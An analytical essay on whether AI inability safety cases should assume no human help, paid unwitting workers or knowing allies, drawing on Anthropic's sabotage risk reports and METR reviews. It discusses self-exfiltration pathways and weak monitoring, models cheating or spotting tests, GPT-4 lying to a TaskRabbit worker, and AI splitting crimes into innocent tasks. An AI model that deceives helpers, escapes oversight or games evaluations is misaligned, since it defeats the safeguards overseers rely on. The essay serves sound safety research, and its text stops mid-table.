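# Whether AI inability claims should assume no human cooperation

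## Inability arguments and three assumptions about human help

An inability argument holds that an AI system is safe to release because it lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe, even with its restrictions removed. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, noted that developers were then relying mainly on arguments of this kind. Each such argument rests on an assumption, stated or not, about human help. It may assume that nobody helps the AI, that the AI can pay people who do not know what their work is for, or that some people know the AI's aim and help it anyway. The choice matters because an AI that cannot receive a parcel or show a passport may be harmless alone but considerably less so once somebody does these things for it. Few writers explicitly debate which assumption an inability claim should use, so a reader has to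 infer their positions from what developers leave out of their reports, how evaluators build their tests and what critics object to.

A safety case is the document that contains such an argument. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems.) The practice comes from industries such as energy and transport, where assurance used to mean following product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that these rules did not make developers think through the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed as an alternative.

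A system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A safety case needs objectives that define "safe enough". In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Arguments connect the objectives to evidence such as test results. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, including assumptions about how people will use the system. An assumption about who might help the AI belongs in the scope, where a reviewer can see it and dispute it. The sketch's sample scope covers access, safeguards and expected gains in capability, but does not mention helpers.

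### How an inability argument works

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the example of a robber and a diamond to explain the different grounds for calling an AI safe. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability) or is in jail (control). The other grounds are that the robber does not steal, and that the head of the security firm vouches for the diamond's safety. Clymer and colleagues say an inability argument must hold "in any realistic setting", and their examples are an unmonitored server and a large supply of computing power. They do not mention people willing to help the AI at this point, but the phrase does not exclude them.

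The argument starts with a red team, testers who take the attacker's side. They list the strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm if all restrictions were removed, for instance after an open release of the model. Testing directly whether an AI can build a bioweapon would be dangerous, so the team designs safe proxy tasks, chosen so that an AI that fails them could not carry out the strategy either. Developers then fine-tune the AI, which means training it further, on these tasks, for example using demonstrations by people who can do them, and check that it still fails. Without this training, the AI might fail tasks it is able to do, because a poor prompt can hide an ability and a more advanced system might deliberately underperform.

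An AI's failure at a task after fine-tuning shows inability only if three conditions hold. The fine-tuning must be good enough to bring out any ability the AI has. The AI must also not pick up the missing ability later, while people are using it. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that infers missing steps toward a biological weapon after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Finally, the red team must be about as inventive as the users and the AI at devising strategies.

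Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some routes to harm. They therefore propose a margin of safety, which means showing that the AI also fails much easier versions of the task, so that a method the red team missed is unlikely to be enough for it to succeed. They are mainly concerned with scaffolding, software that developers or users wrap around a model to make it more effective. Hired human help could also be enough for the AI to succeed, and a margin measured on software tasks gives little idea of how much that help would add.

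Proxy tasks have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, reports that the models it covers could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computing, a key step in copying themselves to new machines. That failure is decent evidence against self-replication by an AI acting alone, but it is very little evidence against it if even one person is willing to lend the AI a name and passport.

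### Misuse claims and autonomy claims

Clymer and colleagues illustrate the method with a table of threats. In one row, terrorists ask a chatbot for a detailed bioweapon recipe, and the proxy task is to correctly answer more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development. In another, AI systems survive and copy themselves on the internet profitably until they have built up large financial resources. The proxy task is to use a browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

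The terrorist row supports a misuse claim, which is about the harm a person could do with the AI's help. Such a claim involves a human by definition, and its natural measure is uplift, which is how much better people perform with the AI than with the tools they already had. The replication row supports an autonomy claim, which is about what an AI could do on its own initiative, and it involves no human accomplice. The strategy in the table uses a Mechanical Turk account to make a profit, though such an account can also be used to hire people.

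Autonomy claims do include some people, chiefly overseers and victims. Balesni and colleagues write about scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Their scenarios include an AI that persuades or coerces politicians and company executives, and they count the ability to sway people with access to critical infrastructure among the AI's dangerous capabilities. These people help only after the AI has influenced them. Balesni and colleagues largely set aside people who are ready to help from the start. They cover only cases in which AI systems are the primary actors, while granting that many of the same scenarios could arise through misuse, insiders or collaboration between humans and AI.

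Newer work makes the same distinction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 empirical studies and considers only loss of control that no human intends. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which deals with cyberattacks, focuses on misuse, where AI assists human attackers, and leaves AI acting autonomously to later research.

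Autonomy claims can also treat people inconsistently. Balesni and colleagues require an inability argument to hold even if no human tries to stop the AI. Assuming no human opposition makes the claim harder to establish, and so more cautious, but assuming no human help makes it easier to establish. An evaluator who makes both assumptions should explain why they are cautious about opposition but not about help.

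The split also leaves a gap, because an AI that starts a plan and finds a person to carry out part of it fits neither kind of claim comfortably. Clymer and colleagues define AI-caused catastrophes broadly enough to cover a mixture of misuse and autonomous action, and a footnote gives the example of AI systems that "autonomously collaborate with bad actors" on weapons of mass destruction. But when they estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds before developers catch one, they consider only the case without malicious users. The checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a check for this sort of problem, which is whether the assumptions of separate safety cases are compatible with each other. A misuse case in which the human does the planning and an autonomy case in which there is no human can both be sound without covering a plan that an AI starts and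 a person helps carry out.

### Helpers as affordances

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI's capabilities from its affordances, the resources and opportunities in its surroundings through which it can affect the world, and from its permissions, the authorisations it has to use them. An AI may be able to write a persuasive email but have no email account to send it from. A willing person is an affordance, just as the account is, but the AI needs capabilities to find that person, give instructions and check the work.

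"Nobody would help it" is therefore an argument from a missing affordance. Balesni and colleagues warn in a footnote that such arguments get harder to make as systems approach autonomy, since a highly autonomous system could gain affordances without its deployer intending it. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more affordances. The claim that nobody would help may still be true of a given system, but changes in the world could make it false even if the model stays the same. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) describes a marketplace, launched in February 2026, where software agents can hire people through a programming interface. Security planners had assumed that attackers must recruit accomplices through slow channels such as dark-web forums or personal networks.

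### The three assumptions and their borders

Each assumption specifies what human help an evaluator grants the AI before it has shown any skill. The AI has to obtain any further help through its own ability, which evaluators can test.

| Assumption | What the AI can count on | What the helpers know |
|---|---|---|
| No-help assumption | No human assistance toward the harmful end; people appear only as overseers, targets and victims | There are no helpers |
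| Paid-worker assumption | Ordinary labour at the going rate | Their own task, but not what it serves |
| Ally assumption | People who help it toward its end and keep on helping | What the AI is trying to bring about |

Whether the AI also starts with money is a separate matter, which an evaluator using the paid-worker assumption has to settle and write down.

If a worker accepts a delivery job and halfway through begins to wonder what is in the boxes, he still falls under the paid-worker assumption, because he does not know. He may then quit or call the police. The assumption has to allow for the AI losing his help this way, since workers in a real labour market ask questions. If he works out the purpose and carries on, he becomes a knowing helper, and an argument that covers only unwitting workers no longer covers him. The hardest case is a worker who half guesses and avoids finding out.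 He is still technically unwitting, but he is more useful to the AI than an honest worker because he will not report anything. An evaluator who counts on workers' suspicion as a safeguard should probably class him with the allies.

A cover story often keeps the worker unwitting. In a well-known test, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for one-off jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the researchers provided the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring somebody, but that the model itself chose to lie about having a vision impairment. This corrects early press accounts, which said the model had hired a human spontaneously.

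A well-paid accomplice who knows the plan but does not care about it counts as an ally for as long as he keeps helping, because the ally assumption depends on knowledge and persistence, regardless of motive. He is easy to misclassify because he is paid, like the delivery man. A believer might be harder to buy off, and a safety case that relies on this difference has to make it explicit.

Under these definitions, an employee who hands over a password because the AI has posed as the IT department is an overseer whom the AI has beaten, not a helper. The AI got the password through its own skill in deception, not through any help the evaluator granted it, so an inability argument has to address this case even under the no-help assumption.

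The user who gave the AI its goal is harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that less human control would be good, but it notes significant uncertainty about how common such motives are. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic systems among the routes to loss of control. Setting the goal explains why the AI would make the attempt, but an inability argument already assumes the attempt. The no-help assumption therefore still holds if the user sets the goal and does nothing more, whereas a user who stays to open accounts and take deliveries is an ally. If the user wanted the loss of control, the boundary that Uuk and colleagues draw excludes both cases.

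### The logical order

Two conditions put the assumptions in a strict order: the AI is free to decline help, and allies can hire workers just as the AI could. Write S₀ for the set of plans open to the AI with no help, S₁ for the plans open to it with paid workers, and S₂ for the plans open to it with allies. An AI that can decline help can still follow any plan it could have followed alone, so S₁ contains everything in S₀. An ally can post a job without telling the worker what it is for, so S₂ contains everything in S₁:

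S₀ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₂

If no plan in S₂ leads to a catastrophe, then no plan in S₁ or S₀ does either. An AI that cannot cause a catastrophe with allies therefore cannot cause one with paid workers, and one that cannot do so with paid workers cannot do so alone.

The result also holds for probabilistic safety cases. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the chances of success of the best plan in each set. Adding plans to a set cannot make its best plan worse, so p₀ ≤ p₁ ≤ p₂. If p₂ is below an acceptable ceiling (Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over a deployment as an example), so are p₀ and p₁.

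Both conditions matter. Three allies with no money to hire anyone may be less useful to an AI than an open labour market, and in that case an evaluator could not infer anything about paid workers from the AI's inability with allies. Help that the AI cannot refuse could ruin a plan that would have worked in secret, for example if an admirer posts about it online. The order also concerns the best plan available, so in an actual test an AI may do worse with a helper than without one because it uses the helper badly.

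The reverse does not hold, because an AI that cannot cause harm with less human help might be able to with more. It might manage every computer-based step of a plan but be unable to collect a parcel without a courier who asks no questions. Another plan might need somebody inside a guarded building who understands what the job is and does it regardless. Casual labour does not supply that person, but a single ally might be enough. If evaluators show that the AI can cause the harm unaided, they refute the inability claim under all three assumptions, but if they show that it cannot do so unaided, they establish the claim only for a world in which nobody helps.

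## The case for assuming no human help

Showing that an AI fails without human help proves less than showing that it fails even with human help, so an evaluator who shows only the first should explain why. Anthropic makes roughly the assumption that no human will help in its reports on what its Claude models might do on their own initiative. There are good reasons for this assumption, but Anthropic mostly doesn't state them.

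### Reasons to assess the AI alone

Different risks call for different evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has separate chapters on sabotage by AI models, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. In the sabotage chapter, the worry is that the model itself has dangerous goals, so Anthropic audits the model's behaviour and monitors how its own staff use it. In the weapons chapters, the dangerous goals come from people. For known weapons, the company relies on filters that block dangerous requests, vetting of users exempt from them, and controls against theft of the model. Filtering questions about pathogens does not stop a model from tampering with safety research, and Anthropic cannot learn a customer's goals by auditing the model's.

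Merging the chapters would also make the results harder to interpret. Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel weapons as low with substantial uncertainty. The weapons rating covers moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing. If the sabotage rating also had to cover such teams, it would be just as uncertain, and readers could no longer tell whether the concern was the model or its customers.

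Generous assumptions about helpers can even make an inability claim meaningless. If the helper is a competent virologist with his own laboratory, he might manage an attack even if his only AI were a chess program, and the chess program would then fail the test too. Misuse assessments avoid this problem by measuring uplift, which subtracts what the person could have done anyway. Autonomy claims usually have no such baseline, so assuming no human help is the simplest way to ensure that the test measures the AI.

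Whether anyone would help is also a fact about the world rather than the model, so a developer cannot establish it by testing the model before release. This is a good argument for wording the claim carefully. "This model cannot cause a catastrophe alone" stays true however many people would help, while "this model cannot cause a catastrophe" might not.

Finally, solo tests are easier to repeat, and their results are easier to compare. Suppose a model completes 9 of 20 tasks with an engineer's help, and its successor completes 12 of 20 with a different engineer. The improvement could come from the model or from the engineer, and an evaluator would need many engineers to tell which, as in an uplift trial. If both models work alone on the same tasks with the same software, differences between engineers can't affect the comparison.

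METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows a practical benefit of testing models without human help, which is that the results can be reused. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had already measured the length of software tasks that several Claude models could complete, and it could use those results when Anthropic asked for a review. Even results from models working alone are not always comparable. METR found 5 runs in which Claude Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Claude Opus 4.6 did, but warned that it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Including a human helper would have introduced another difference between the tests.

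### What Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 is the clearest example of the no-help assumption in use. It covers Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Sabotage here means that a model, acting on its own, uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The report includes threats that the model's actions largely cause and excludes those in which "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role".

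The same exclusion appears in Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, also sets aside intentional misuse. None of the three introductions contains an argument for the choice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues come closest to an explanation when they say that Anthropic's safety policy had so far mainly dealt with human misuse, but that it also contains commitments about risks that start with the model's own behaviour.

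Read literally, the word "intentional" limits this exclusion to knowing allies. Help from unwitting workers, such as a courier who does not know what he is carrying, stays within the scope of the sabotage report. Anthropic discusses such help once. It notes that a misaligned copy of the model might pass plans to other copies by asking users to post on social media on its behalf, and it answers that automatic monitors or employees would see the text. But none of the report's eight pathways to catastrophe depends on hired labour, even though the stated scope does not exclude it.

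### The self-exfiltration pathway

Outside help would probably matter most to the pathway Anthropic calls self-exfiltration and autonomous operation. In this pathway, the model copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server. It sets up the software it needs to run there, then earns or steals money to pay for more computing power. It would then have better odds of causing harm in other ways, because Anthropic could no longer monitor it.

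Getting the weights out would take a small number of complex and highly suspicious actions. Keeping the operation going undetected would take sustained work that Anthropic considers near or beyond the limits of Opus 4.6. Anthropic rates five factors that reduce the risk. The table shows these ratings beside those for Mythos Preview two months later, along with what a helper could change.

| Mitigating factor | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | What a helper could change |
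|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the propensity to try | Moderate | Moderate | Little at first, but a helper could supply prompts that trigger bad behaviour |
| Anthropic monitors internal use | Moderate | Weak | Little, unless the helper works at Anthropic |
| The stakes are limited even if the model escapes | Moderate | Moderate | Possibly a lot |
| Security measures protect the weights | Weak | Weak | Little, unless the helper works at Anthropic |
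| The model is bad at funding itself after escaping | Weak | Not listed | Almost everything |

Only the self-funding factor is directly about an AI working alone. Anthropic expects that an escaped model would struggle to support itself while accomplishing anything else, and that it might well shut down because of technical errors or a lack of money. A human sympathiser could pay its bills and, if they knew how to run a server, fix many of the technical errors. But Anthropic rates this factor as weak, so removing it would not weaken Anthropic's conclusion much.

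Claims that the stakes are limited are harder to classify. Anthropic argues that even if a model escaped, secured computing power and kept running, this would have relatively little potential for catastrophic harm compared with most of the other pathways. It adds that catching a model in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it. This reasoning assumes the model has a server and the means to keep it running, but it does not address what the model could do with people working for it. The judgement may not hold if the model has that help.

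The other three factors mostly concern what happens before the weights leave Anthropic, where an outsider can do little. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checks at least 10% of the edits and commands that Claude writes in the company's coding tool. (METR recommended raising this share closer to 100%.) An accomplice on the staff could do more than an outsider. Anthropic says its protections cover some forms of insider risk, and it expects the model to have no more access than a single insider, but an employee working with the model would amount to a second insider.

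Anthropic also considers one case in which a person gives the model a plan, by poisoning its training data with detailed instructions on what to do and how to coordinate. It concedes that its safeguards might then be somewhat less effective, but doubts that the instructions would help very much, because the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen. An ally who stays in contact, however, can adapt the plan for the model. He could also supply jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training), which Anthropic thinks a newly escaped copy would probably need before it cooperated.

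The low risk rating for this pathway therefore depends mainly on the model's apparent lack of motive and the chance of catching it, and only slightly on its lack of money. That makes the no-help assumption less important here than the phrase "autonomous operation" suggests, though it still has some relevance. Anthropic says that limits on the model's abilities often play an indirect role, because simple monitoring can catch a clumsy model. A human adviser could make the model less clumsy and therefore harder to catch.

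### What changed for Mythos Preview

Self-funding is missing from both the summary table and the list of factors in the text of the April report. The February table omits it too, but that table shows additional factors only if they are moderate or strong, and self-funding was weak. The April table includes weak factors, so the same rule doesn't explain the omission there.

Anthropic no longer listed weak self-funding as a separate reason for confidence, and it does not explain the omission. The omission does not establish that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could pay its own way, because the same passage still describes a self-sufficient operation as near or beyond the limits of the model's capabilities.

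The downgrade of monitoring from moderate to weak probably matters more. It leaves only two moderate factors, the model's lack of propensity and the limited stakes, and the second is the one helpers could most easily undermine. So the April argument may depend more on the absence of helpers than the February one did, even though it no longer includes the factor most obviously about the model acting alone. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for previous models.

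### Outside review and the August report

METR agreed with Anthropic that self-exfiltration contributes little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, and found both the evidence and the reasoning sufficient. It also agreed that low risk on all eight pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall. It did not question the exclusion of intentional human harm. This only weakly supports the exclusion, because METR was reviewing the report's claims within their stated scope and Anthropic could veto publication of the review.

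METR's main concerns were that the model might recognise alignment tests as tests and that there was very limited evidence on the upper limits of what it could do autonomously. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five initially said this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspected the follow-up might have pressured them. It recommended more rigorous tests to rule out dangerous capabilities and thought such tests were still feasible. Solo tests may be easy to repeat and compare, but this doesn't help readers much if the developer surveys its staff instead of running such tests.

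In its review of an earlier draft, METR also objected that misalignment could spread among copies of the model outside Anthropic. METR wrote that Anthropic, by limiting its overall assessment to internal use, seemed to have assumed this would not happen without reasoning about it. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report. Although the objection was about copies of the model, it applies equally well to human helpers, who are also mostly outside Anthropic.

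The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report considers human involvement at a different point, the origin of the misalignment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary of the 186-page report, Anthropic again analyses eight pathways, including self-exfiltration, but now separates misalignment that emerges naturally from misalignment that a person or an AI engineers deliberately. It judges the risk from engineered misalignment to be low, on the grounds that evading its monitoring would be difficult and few actors would have a motive to try. The summary describes this argument as unsatisfying.

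People in this category tamper with the model beforehand rather than help it later. But the claim that few would be motivated is just as much a claim about human behaviour, so it needs evidence about humans. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and does not mention human helpers.

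### The gap between misuse and autonomy

Suppose a customer's AI assistant tries to get a copy of itself running where nobody can switch it off. It tells a user its goal and its reasons, and he agrees to rent the server in his own name. Bowman and colleagues' description of risks that start with the model's own behaviour fits this case, since the AI began the plan. The exclusion in the sabotage report also seems to apply, because the user's deliberate act is central. The weapons chapters do not cover him either, since he is not trying to make a weapon, so his case is left out of both kinds of assessment.

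Such gaps are the main objection to dividing the work between misuse and autonomy. If the autonomy and misuse chapters each put their risk at no more than 0.1%, the total is at most 0.2% only if no risk falls outside both chapters. A deceived user is a milder version of the problem, because the literal scope of the sabotage report includes him, but testing the AI alone will not show what it could do with his help.

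METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) similarly argues that Anthropic's argument in another chapter of the February report missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. In both cases, asking whether the AI can do the whole job alone leaves out what it can do with people.

A defender of the division could assign each plan to a chapter according to who began it. The user with the server would then belong in the autonomy chapter, which would close the gap but force that chapter to drop its assumption of no human help. Moving him to the misuse chapter is no better, because uplift measures what a person gains from the AI, but the danger here is what the AI gains from the person.

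Anthropic's own method suggests a better defense of the assumption. The company claims that its listed pathways to catastrophe, together with others that have similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover the vast majority of the risk. An AI with a human helper still needs a motive, and if it starts inside Anthropic, it still has to get past the monitors. Many assisted plans would therefore fail for the same reasons as unassisted ones. Trying to recruit people might also expose the AI.

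This reply is convincing for plans that begin inside Anthropic, but less so for the customer's assistant. For outside users, Anthropic has no monitoring aimed at sabotage beyond the ordinary channels through which users and researchers can volunteer reports, and a willing helper will not report the plan. Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of the risk to come from internal use, where its models have the most powerful access. That is plausible for tampering with AI research, but less obviously true of plans the model could complete only with a person's help.

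Experience after release also gives the assumption some support. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anyone who wanted to help the model cause harm could have tried during that time. But a few weeks is too short to learn much about rare helpers, and the next model may be better at using them.

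### Help that the AI obtains for itself

Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous system could gain affordances its deployer never meant to give it. For example, an AI with an internet connection might open an email account, earn a little money online and use the money to hire somebody. If they are right, then as models get stronger, their access to human help will depend less on whether anyone volunteers and more on their own skill at finding and persuading people.

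By April, Anthropic was already giving less weight to arguments that a model lacked the affordances to cause harm. It wrote that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in its risk pathways, so limited affordances alone could not rule out any of them. This mainly concerned access that Anthropic had granted in the ordinary course of work, and it does not show that the model could get people to work for it.

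The no-help assumption can accommodate this objection, because it assumes only that the AI starts without help. Evaluators could check whether the AI can earn money, find a suitable person, explain a task and persuade someone who is hesitant. If it fails every one of these tests, that is evidence that it will work alone. If it succeeds, an inability argument has to account for the people it could recruit.

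These tests lose some of the simplicity that made solo testing attractive, because they need real people, who vary, or simulated people, who may be easier or harder to persuade. They can show whether an AI is able to recruit a stranger, but no test of the AI will show whether an enthusiast will offer it a server without being asked.

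## The case for assuming paid workers who do not know the purpose

In 2023, GPT-4 got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, which showed that a worker who accepts an ordinary excuse can get software past a check designed to stop it. The episode is weak evidence that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring a person, since the testers suggested it, and no evidence that it could have opened an account, since they supplied the login.

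The no-help assumption treats that CAPTCHA as a real obstacle. The main argument for assuming paid workers instead is that treating it as a small expense is closer to the truth.

### Labour as something an AI can buy

Anyone with money can hire a courier or a decorator, and customers rarely have to explain what the job is for. To get a parcel collected, an AI only has to describe the job and offer a price that a courier accepts, whereas a knowing ally would have to accept the AI's aim or at least not mind it. Language models are already good at writing clear instructions and answering questions about them.

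The assumption that an AI could pay people who do not know the purpose of their work is less speculative than it may sound. Very few people may be willing to help an AI out of conviction, but millions sell their labour to strangers.

Evaluators also grant an AI other things that money can buy. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, allow it a large supply of computing power. An evaluator who lets the AI rent computers at the market rate needs a reason not to let it hire a courier at the market rate. Marketplaces that take job postings directly from software have weakened one possible reason, which is that software can rent a server in seconds, whereas hiring people takes phone calls and trust.

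### What is for sale on RentAHuman

RentAHuman is a new marketplace where software can hire people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* analysed the 303 job listings publicly visible there on 20 February 2026. Two researchers independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security and sorted the relevant ones by type of abuse. They agreed closely on both relevance and type (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.86 and 0.81 respectively). When they could not settle a disagreement about relevance, they counted the listing as harmless.

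| Type of abuse | Listings | Share of all 303 | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the ground | 12 | 4.0% | $10 |
| Account and credential fraud | 8 | 2.6% | $13 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | 1.7% | $1 |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | 1.7% | $4 |
| Posing as somebody else at work | 4 | 1.3% | $60 an hour |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 0.3% | $60 |

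These add up to 35 listings, or 12% of the total. Elsewhere the study reports 51 abusive listings, or 17%, without explaining the difference. Both figures probably overstate the danger, because the reconnaissance type includes a request to hand a man a cold soft drink at a door in Barcelona and seven requests to phone a public library.

The library calls nevertheless illustrate how unwitting labour might work. The listings asked workers to confirm opening hours and send the answers to an address that fed them directly into a program. Anyone who took the job would have seen one harmless instruction, with no indication of what the answers were for.

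Labour on the site is cheap. The median price was $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings at about a million dollars, and more than a third of listings offered less than $10. However, most of the work could be done from anywhere, and only 14 listings required somebody to be at a particular place. Physical presence is the kind of help an AI most obviously lacks.

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launch, but this is a poor guide to how much work people did. Posters had marked 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those had no worker recorded as hired. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places, and the study's figures for the share filled range from 0.8% to about 2.4%. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that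 many posters get free work this way, though some may have closed listings they no longer needed.

It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI systems. People using the website apparently posted 204 of the 303 listings, and the other 99 came through channels meant for software. But a person can use those channels too, and an AI can operate a web browser, so these counts don't show how many employers were AI systems. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation but not that an AI decided what to ask for. The study found direct evidence of people automating abuse, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents going beyond what their users had approved. Workers had even less information, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the listings.

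This evidence all comes from one snapshot of a new site, and more than half of the listings date from its launch week. The study shows that software can advertise for human labour and at what price, but it provides much less evidence about what an AI could get done with it.

### Two lamps in Cairo

An experiment from October 2026 is more informative on this point. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, describe how OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol directed two workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts, or 19 hours per worker. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds for parts, transport and technicians. Its task was to deliver as many USB desk lamps as possible, assembled from components, and it delivered two.

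The early stages went quite well. The model sent exact part codes, a worker bought the parts, and a technician next door to the shop wired the first light for 50 pounds. The light was mounted on a phone stand that cost 180 pounds, and it worked by the third shift. Once a light and a stand were in the same place, a worker could assemble a lamp in only five to ten minutes.

The model then ran short of stands because it had bought one of the five in the shop and never got the other four. It sent parts for six more lights to a technician 75 minutes away, spending 865 pounds on rides to get 600 pounds' worth of labour. Rides and a courier accounted for about two thirds of the 3,045 pounds the workers reported spending.

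The workers also made mistakes, one about 0.45 an hour and the other about 0.76, or roughly 23 over the whole experiment. For example, they misread instructions or changed their route without saying so. They often failed to report whether they had made a purchase, and the system held back the money until they did. By the last afternoon, the system showed only about 100 pounds available to the model, although the workers had reported spending less than half of its budget. Ahmed and Khalil conclude that the model stayed at two lamps more because of its own decisions than because of outside setbacks.

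The workers gathered information as well as carrying things. The model's calls and emails to businesses, about 60 in all, and four web forms produced no usable quote, partly because its email and phone tools worked badly. All the information it could act on came from the workers' own calls and visits. An evaluator who counts only the physical work of paid helpers may underestimate them, because a person on site can also find out what a shop has in stock.

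Ahmed and Khalil do not mention an operator stepping in during the shifts. But they supplied the two workers and paid them from a separate budget, so the model never had to recruit anyone or divide a budget between wages and parts. The workers also had instructions to refuse illegal or dangerous requests, and a command that would stop the project.

One run shows that something is possible but gives little idea of how often it would work, a distinction that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) applies to AI agents in general. Ahmed and Khalil therefore used the chat records to build a repeatable simulation of the first two shifts. The model averaged 1.0 lamp per run, but 9.2 with a page of notes on where to buy parts, who could wire them and what to avoid. Another copy of the model played the workers and the shops, so nobody knows whether the improvement would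 carry over to real people. If it did, a developer could not safely rely on a model being a poor manager, because a page of local knowledge might be enough to change that.

### A shop with an AI manager

An agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, had to find its own workers, unlike the Cairo model. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card to run a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, quoted by Blooloop, says Luna used gig workers to build the shop, found painters on Yelp and instructed them by phone. Luna also advertised for staff, held about 20 interviews and hired two people. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* adds that some applicants reportedly did not realise they were talking to an AI.

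However, Luna's operators helped it considerably. They signed the lease and assisted with permits. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Software compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

The lab also had to prompt Luna to deal with an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. For months it only gave the employee warnings and extra training. When the lab asked it to look up its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit, it recommended dismissal. People at the lab reviewed the decision and carried it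 out.

Luna could find strangers, explain a job to them and get a room painted, but it supervised its staff poorly and relied on a company for anything that needed a legal person. Nearly all of these details come from Andon Labs itself, although the lab has been open about Luna's failures.

Neither trial hid a purpose from the workers, so neither tested the condition that matters most here. People who know the goal can correct a manager's mistakes. Willison (2026) reports that the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. In Cairo, a worker helped design a stand made of card and later, when the model had gone silent, suggested setting off for the delivery address. A worker who doesn't know what a job is for can't rescue it in this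 way. Results with informed workers may therefore overstate what an AI could achieve with workers who don't know the purpose.

### Workers without guilty knowledge

Fear of prison is one reason people refuse to help with a crime, but it only affects people who know they are helping with one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how UK criminal law would treat workers whom an AI hires. The law treats someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime as an "innocent agent", a kind of instrument, and whoever set the crime in motion as the perpetrator.

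Krook argues that an AI could divide a criminal plan into tasks that are each lawful and unremarkable, and give them to different people. None of the workers would then know enough to be guilty. Normally, whoever planned the crime would be responsible instead, but the law does not recognise an AI as a person who can form an intention. If the user never wanted a crime and the developer did not foresee one, there may be nobody to convict.

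He works through five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the AI, the developer and the worker would be criminally liable.

| Scenario | User | AI | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI goes beyond lawful instructions | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| A user orders the crime | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
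| Several users give instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
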